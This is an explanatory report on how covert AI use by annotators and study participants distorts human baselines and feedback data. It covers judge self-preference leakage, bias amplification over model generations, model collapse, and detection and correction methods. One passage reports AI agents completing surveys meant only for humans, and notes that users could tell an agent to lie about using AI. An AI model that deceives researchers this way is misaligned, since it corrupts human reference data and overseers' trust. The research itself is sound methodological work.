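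Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests, then trained separate student models on each set of answers. To measure leakage, they compared the win rates that two judges gave the same student. If GPT-4o gave its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score is the mean of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

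| Relationship between the model that wrote the training data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These results are for GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, with students based on the small model Mistral 7B. When the judges were GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. The score only compares the judges with each other, so this could mean either that neither favoured its own student or that both had the same preferences.

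Leakage grew with the share of AI-written training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics. Much of it came from style. In a later test, rewriting the students' answers to remove distinctive style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help.

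How far this applies to people who copy an AI depends on what they copy. The closest match is a project in which some annotators paste a chatbot's answers into the training data and others ask the same chatbot to rate the trained model. The developer would believe that some people wrote the examples and others approved the results, when the chatbot did both. Annotators who rewrite the chatbot's answers in their own words would probably pass on less of its style.

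Leakage is likely to be smaller if annotators copy only the chatbot's choices between answers. When Li and colleagues trained on the AI models' preferences instead of their written answers, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. If the people who rate the trained model work unaided, this kind of leakage shouldn't occur unless they have come to share the chatbot's preferences. These are predictions, because Li and colleagues tested AI models, not people copying them.

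### Errors over repeated generations

A new model's answers and judgments can find their way into the training data for its successor, if annotators use the new model for their work. A simple recursion shows how an error could build up:

m(t+1) = (1 − k)h + k(m(t) + b)

Here m(t) is the judgment of model generation t, such as how often it picks the longer of two answers, h is people's unaided judgment, k is the share of labels copied from the current model, and b is the distortion added in each round. The gap between the model and people, m − h, settles at kb/(1 − k). This is 0.43b when annotators copy 30% of labels and 4b when they copy 80%.

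Suppose people prefer the longer answer 40% of the time, the first model does the same, and each round adds a distortion of 5 percentage points.

| Share of labels copied | Final gap | Preference after 5 rounds | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11b | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| 30% | 0.43b | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | b | 44.8% | 45% |
| 80% | 4b | 53.4% | 60% |
| 90% | 9b | 58.4% | 85% |

When annotators copy 30% of labels, the error stays small and stops growing almost immediately. When they copy 80%, the model's preference crosses 50% in the fourth round, so it ends up preferring longer answers although most people prefer shorter ones. If annotators copied every label, no human judgments would correct the model, and the error would grow by b each round until it reached the end of the scale.

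*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a related result for data that accumulates over time. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels (here k is a count, not a share), and training adds a bias of at most δ, the total bias can't exceed δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 1.43δ with 30% model labels and 5δ with 80%. The recursion gives the same multiples of b for the labels that annotators copy, because those labels include the latest distortion as well as the settled gap.

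The size of the distortion depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of healthcare workers in which two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors and nothing in the image distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, while one that picks labels at random in those proportions will keep the ratio at two to one. Similarly, a chatbot that always picks the more popular answer would turn a 60–40 split among people into 100–0. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, feedback amplified gender bias in image labels and toxicity in generated text, but some other systems remained stable.

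Unaided judgment is fixed in the recursion, but in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, contact with a biased AI moved people's own first answers towards its bias. Suppose people close a tenth of the gap between themselves and the model in each round. With 30% copying and a 5-point distortion, the gap settles at about 1.9 points instead of 2.1, but people's own preference moves by about 0.19 points every round, and the model's moves with it. A developer who compared each model only with people from the same year would see a small, steady gap and miss that both were drifting.

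### Model collapse

The recursion tracks a bias in one direction, but repeated training on AI output can also destroy variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models' performance as developers train successive generations on more and more AI-generated data. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so rare content can disappear by chance. An opinion held by one person in a hundred will be missing from a random sample of 100 answers 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from such a sample can't recover it.

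According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that errors accumulate first and rare events later disappear permanently. The equivalent in feedback data would be the loss of minority preferences. A reward model could represent the majority well but lose any sign that other people disagree.

Keeping the original human data limits the problem. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when AI-generated data replaced real data, but not when it accumulated alongside real data. Researchers still disagree about how general this result is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even when training data mixed real and AI-generated data, and suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*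 (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data, which keeping the original data and adding fresh real data would both slow.

These remedies depend on knowing which data is human. Suppose a developer plans to use half human and half AI labels, but annotators secretly copied 30% of the "human" labels from AI. The true AI share is 65%, and under the recursion the final gap rises from b to 1.86b. Data from before chatbots would be safer, but it doesn't include people's judgments of new subjects or of answers that older models couldn't have written. New data needs reliable records of how people produced it.

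### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the feedback loop between people and AI could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. An AI learns what people believe and repeats it to them. People take this as independent support and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and repeats the beliefs again, so the same evidence is counted many times.

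In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. People keep making their own unbiased measurements, but they also learn from the AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both weights are just above 0.1. The risk for large populations may be lower than it looks, because people and AI systems may give each individual less weight as the group grows. The model leaves out forces such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

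Unlike in the recursion, people no longer hold a fixed view that pulls the model back. Even their own accurate measurements can't correct the group, because repeated evidence gains weight faster than new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic such as population decline and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that drew its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and clustered near one end of the scale. The model was told how much to trust the authority, so real people might have held on to their views or sought other evidence.

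The full chain from annotators' AI use to worse models over several generations has been shown only in calculations and simulations. Researchers studying data feedback and model collapse have trained real models, but in loops they set up themselves. The closest evidence from ordinary use is Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion.

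The variety of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced the old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these losses were statistically significant.

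Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Users may have changed what they used the chatbot for, and a narrower range of topics doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. The data contains users' messages but no preference labels, so it can't show whether a reward model would have learned anything different. The researchers suggest AI companies could test the hypothesis better by running randomised experiments on their own chatbots and following users for longer.

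## Preventing, detecting and correcting for AI use in human data

Researchers can try to prevent undisclosed AI use, look for it afterwards or adjust their results for it. None of these steps restores a skill that people have lost, and stricter rules may drive away more people who dislike working without AI. Higher pay is the only measure that might attract people who would otherwise refuse to take part, and METR's trials leave it uncertain whether it would.

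| Remedy | Possible benefit | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Deters people who are willing to follow rules | May make others less willing to admit AI use |
| Disabling copy and paste | Makes a chatbot slower to use | Removes evidence of who used one |
| Logging keystrokes and pasting | Identifies likely AI users | Misses retyped answers and intrudes on privacy |
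| Supervising or recording sessions | Deters or reveals AI use on the recorded screen | Costs more and can miss a second device |
| Restricting devices | Blocks AI tools during the session | Requires equipment and can't prevent use at home |
| Raising pay | May attract people who would otherwise refuse | Performance bonuses can reward cheating |
| Offering amnesty | Lets researchers exclude people who admit AI use | Depends on people's honesty |

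### Requests and technical hurdles

In their July 2023 follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues tested requests and technical hurdles together. They asked some of the 720 Prolific workers directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, asked others to summarise the abstract in their own words, and made no request of the rest. They also showed some workers the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy its text, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each of the nine groups.

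| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%, from 27.6% to about 16%. Neither the request nor a hurdle achieved this alone. Each group had about 80 people, and the estimates have margins of error of 4 to 7 percentage points, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

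The direct request may also have made people less honest about using AI. Without a hurdle, the share of people who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0% with the request, while the classifier's estimate fell by less than four percentage points. But 9.1% admitted it in the group that received the same request and couldn't copy and paste, so the pattern wasn't consistent. Across the study, only 11 of the 31 people who met a stricter test for signs of AI use admitted it.

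Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, the direct request reduced the share of essential keywords by 6.2%. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as evidence that prevention can lower the quality of people's work. But the classifier may have missed some AI-written summaries, which tend to keep more keywords. If the request reduced the number of these summaries, the average would have fallen even if the human-written ones were just as good.

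Xu and Malkin tested both measures in 2025, separately and on different platforms. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to agree to complete the survey without AI, and another 50 received no request. They flagged none of the first group for AI use and 4 of the second. The difference could be due to chance, and zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Researchers disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. This figure isn't comparable with the 83.7% they flagged without the restriction, because their main signs of AI use depended on copying and pasting. The restriction also didn't reliably improve the data. Of the responses, 29.4% were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7% of participants, which suggests that they had altered or disabled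 the survey's monitoring code. In a human baseline, replacing AI use with careless answers would make the score too low instead of too high.

Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave copying and pasting enabled. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) recommends disabling it, where feasible, in studies that need strictly human answers. The better choice depends on what else the researchers can observe. If they have only a log of what people typed and pasted, disabling copying and pasting removes their best evidence of AI use, but if they also record the screen, they can still see who opens a chatbot.

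Asking participants not to use AI can also stop some AI agents from completing surveys. When Xu and Malkin included this request in a survey, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's completed only 7. When they disabled copying and pasting instead, Perplexity's agent never finished the survey, but Claude's finished it 18 times. The agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, though Xu and Malkin note that users could tell an agent to lie about this.

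### Logs, supervision and incentives

Pasted text is more informative than most other records of behaviour. Xu and Malkin found that using frequent switching between browser tabs as a sign of AI use produced many false alarms and missed many suspected AI users, and that the number of mouse clicks did not help. Asking participants whom they would like to have dinner with was more useful. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153 people. The question would still have missed the remaining 30 suspects, and newer chatbots may answer it differently.

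Expert baselines can justify more expensive checks. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' biological abilities, researchers paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. The researchers banned AI help, checked screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork and compared the submissions with AI models' answers. Like METR's recordings, screenshots would miss a chatbot on a phone, and similarity to an AI's answer is weak evidence of AI use if a task has only a few good solutions. Blocking AI on study devices, as in the biology trial with novices, is stricter but still can't prevent use at home.

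Researchers who can't supervise everyone could supervise a sample. Kang and colleagues gave the same visual test to 100 people online and 20 in a laboratory with a calibrated monitor and gaze recording. A similar comparison could reveal AI use, because if unsupervised people scored much higher than similar people under supervision, AI help would be a likely explanation. With groups of 100 and 20, however, the difference would have to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so they would probably miss a small amount of cheating.

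Several experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to give people incentives to follow the rules, rather than rely only on monitoring. This is difficult because the bonuses that make people try hard also give them a reason to cheat. Paying mainly for time, and making any bonus depend on a complete recording, might reduce this problem.

The interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. Paskov and colleagues had not tested this, but Xu and Malkin's survey gives some idea of its limits. Participants were told that admitting AI use would not affect their pay, but on the standard Mechanical Turk survey only 38.8% admitted it, less than half the share that the researchers flagged.

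### Why detectors are weak evidence about one person

AI-text detectors, like the classifiers in the 2023 studies, need written answers, so they can't be used on a multiple-choice baseline. Velutharambath and colleagues summarize research showing that, even on written answers, detectors become much less accurate when someone has paraphrased the text or when it differs from their training data. Passages that a person and an AI wrote together are harder still to classify. The researchers conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in online studies.

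The rules for OpenAI's contractors that Cox reported on also prohibit AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). OpenAI may consider detectors inaccurate, or it may want to keep confidential work out of outside tools. Either way, a reviewer who follows the rule can't accuse a colleague based on a detector's score, and there is a good statistical reason not to.

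When fewer answers are AI-written, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 240 of those and 70 human answers, so 23% of the flagged answers are human. If AI wrote only 50, as might happen in a well-supervised baseline, it flags 40 of those and 95 human answers, so 70% of the flagged answers are human.

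Researchers often act on weaker evidence than this. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, and 44 of them had noticed AI-written answers in their own data. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors. Nearly two-thirds relied on a style that seemed typical of AI, and as many relied on unusually fast completion. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users, however, were if anything slower than other people. More than half of the 44 researchers excluded the suspicious answers, and 38.6% rejected workers' submissions.

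### Correcting a group's result

A detector that can't settle an individual case can still help to estimate how much AI a group used, if researchers know its error rates. Let s be the share of answers that AI wrote, c the share of AI answers that the detector catches and w the share of human answers that it wrongly flags. The total share it flags is

f = cs + w(1 − s)

which rearranges to

s = (f − w) / (c − w)

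If a detector flags 30% of answers, catches 80% of AI answers and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, the estimated AI share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%. This is close to the share flagged because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. With other error rates, the estimate could be far from 30%.

| AI answers caught | Human answers wrongly flagged | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
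| 80% | 5% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% |

Sampling adds more uncertainty, because with 200 answers the 95% confidence interval around 29% runs from about 20% to 38% even if the error rates are exactly right. Veselovsky and colleagues used this kind of correction in their study of 168 workers, which raised their estimate only from 33.3% to 35.4%. They took the error rates from the classifier's training data, so the correction could be wrong if workers edited the AI's text in ways that made it harder to recognise.

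The next step is to estimate what people would have scored without AI. If the recorded average is R, the AI scores m and a share s of participants gave it the whole test, the unaided average is

h = (R − sm) / (1 − s)

For a recorded score of 69%, an AI share of 30% and an AI score of 90%, this gives (69 − 27) / 0.7 = 60%. The calculation recovers the unaided score from the earlier example of covert use, but only under these assumptions:

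- **The AI share is right.** If it were 20%, the estimated unaided score would be 64%, and if it were 38%, the estimate would be 56%.
- **AI users scored as well as the AI.** If they averaged 80% because they used it for only some of the questions, the estimate would be 64%.
- **AI users were as able as everyone else.** If they would have scored 45% by themselves, the true unaided average of the whole group would be 55.5%. The 60% would describe only the people who worked alone.
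- **The other participants behaved normally.** Some may have given up, or tried harder, because they suspected that others were cheating.

Researchers can check the AI's score by giving it the test, if they know which model people used. The assumption about AI users' ability is much harder to check, because researchers can't observe how well those users would have done alone.

Excluding the flagged answers is simpler but removes only part of the error. In the same example, the detector would keep 63 human answers and 6 AI answers from every 100, with an average score of about 63%. The 7 human answers it wrongly removed might also be unusually good, if fluent writing tends to look like AI. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after such exclusions. This usefully shows how much the exclusions matter, but here it would give 69% and 63%, both above the true score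 of 60%.

### Records of how people produced the data

A provenance record is a note of who or what produced a piece of data and with what help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* how missing records reversed one of their results. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people, some working alone and some with AI help, and took each group's most common answer to each question. Some of the data predated their rating platform and had no label for AI help, so it counted as unassisted by default.

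The error came from the number of people voting, not from hidden AI help. On one set of factual questions, the old data raised the unassisted group's average to 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted groups. The extra votes made the unassisted group look stronger than it was, which reversed the apparent effect of AI help.

Comparing majority votes from groups of different sizes can make AI help seem harmful even when it improves accuracy. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, people are right 65% of the time alone and 68% with AI help, and that their errors are independent. In groups of three, the majority is right 72% of the time without help and 76% with it. If the unassisted group has seven people instead, its majority is right 80% of the time, which is higher than the 76% for three people with AI help.

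Shi and colleagues set aside the old judgments for all eight of their datasets. They also found an error that made AI help look more effective on questions about different cultures. Their software discarded answers in an unexpected format, which removed 25.8% of the unassisted answers but 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose screens restricted what people could enter. Discarding these answers accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage. A single total for exclusions would have hidden the problem, so researchers need to report exclusions separately for each condition.

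If AI-assisted answers lost their labels and entered a human reference, the reference would probably contain more of the AI's mistakes. On questions that the AI model got wrong, Shi and colleagues' unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that had seen candidate answers from an AI. The researchers can't confirm that they assigned people to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

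Researchers can avoid Shi and colleagues' mistake by recording AI use as unknown when the information is missing, instead of assuming that people worked alone. Where AI help is allowed, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which tool each person used, what kind of help it gave and how far they relied on it. If a person answers both before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, researchers can keep both answers so that they still have the person's independent judgment. In the survey, 27.3% of the researchers who had noticed AI-written answers kept some of them with a label, but 13.6% kept some without any special treatment. Without labels, anyone who later trains a model on the data has no simple way to remove the AI-written answers.

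### A minimum report

The table lists what a human baseline or feedback dataset should report about AI use, and how much of each item *STREAM (ChemBio)* already covers. The standard separates minimum requirements from details needed for full credit, and adds provisional advice for uplift studies.

| Item | What to report | Coverage in STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When people did the work | Not among the baseline criteria |
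| Tools allowed | Search engines, software and reference material | Minimum requirement |
| AI access | Which models people could use, and for what | Only as part of the tools allowed |
| Enforcement | How researchers blocked or checked for AI | Advice for uplift studies |
| Exclusions | How many answers they removed, from which groups and why | Problems with compliance, for full credit |
| Refusals | How many people declined, left or withheld tasks, and why | Likely sampling bias, for full credit |
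| Usual AI use | How often participants use AI for similar work | Advice for uplift studies |

The date shows which AI models people could have used, covertly or otherwise. Refusals and participants' usual AI use help readers judge whether they resemble the wider profession. It is easy to forget to report how researchers enforced a ban on AI. STREAM's own example of a good report mentions that participants couldn't use AI tools, but not how the ban was enforced.

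These items supplement the usual details of a baseline. The checklist in *Position* covers how researchers should design, run and report baselines. STREAM cites that paper on sample size, recruitment, statistical uncertainty, incentives and differences between the human and AI versions of a test. Such details can affect results as much as AI use does. When Kang and colleagues replaced two-option questions with the benchmarks' original versions, which had up to five options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

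Feedback datasets should include the same information about the people who supply the judgments. For human graders, STREAM calls for reporting who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. However, shared AI use can also raise agreement.

A standard helps only if developers follow it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' spring 2025 reports with STREAM and found that many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. Even Shi and colleagues, who describe their own errors in unusual detail, lack complete counts of the people they recruited, rejected or lost. Most of the instructions they checked also didn't specify whether participants could search the web, so nobody can now tell how many of the "unassisted" judgments involved a search engine or its AI summaries.
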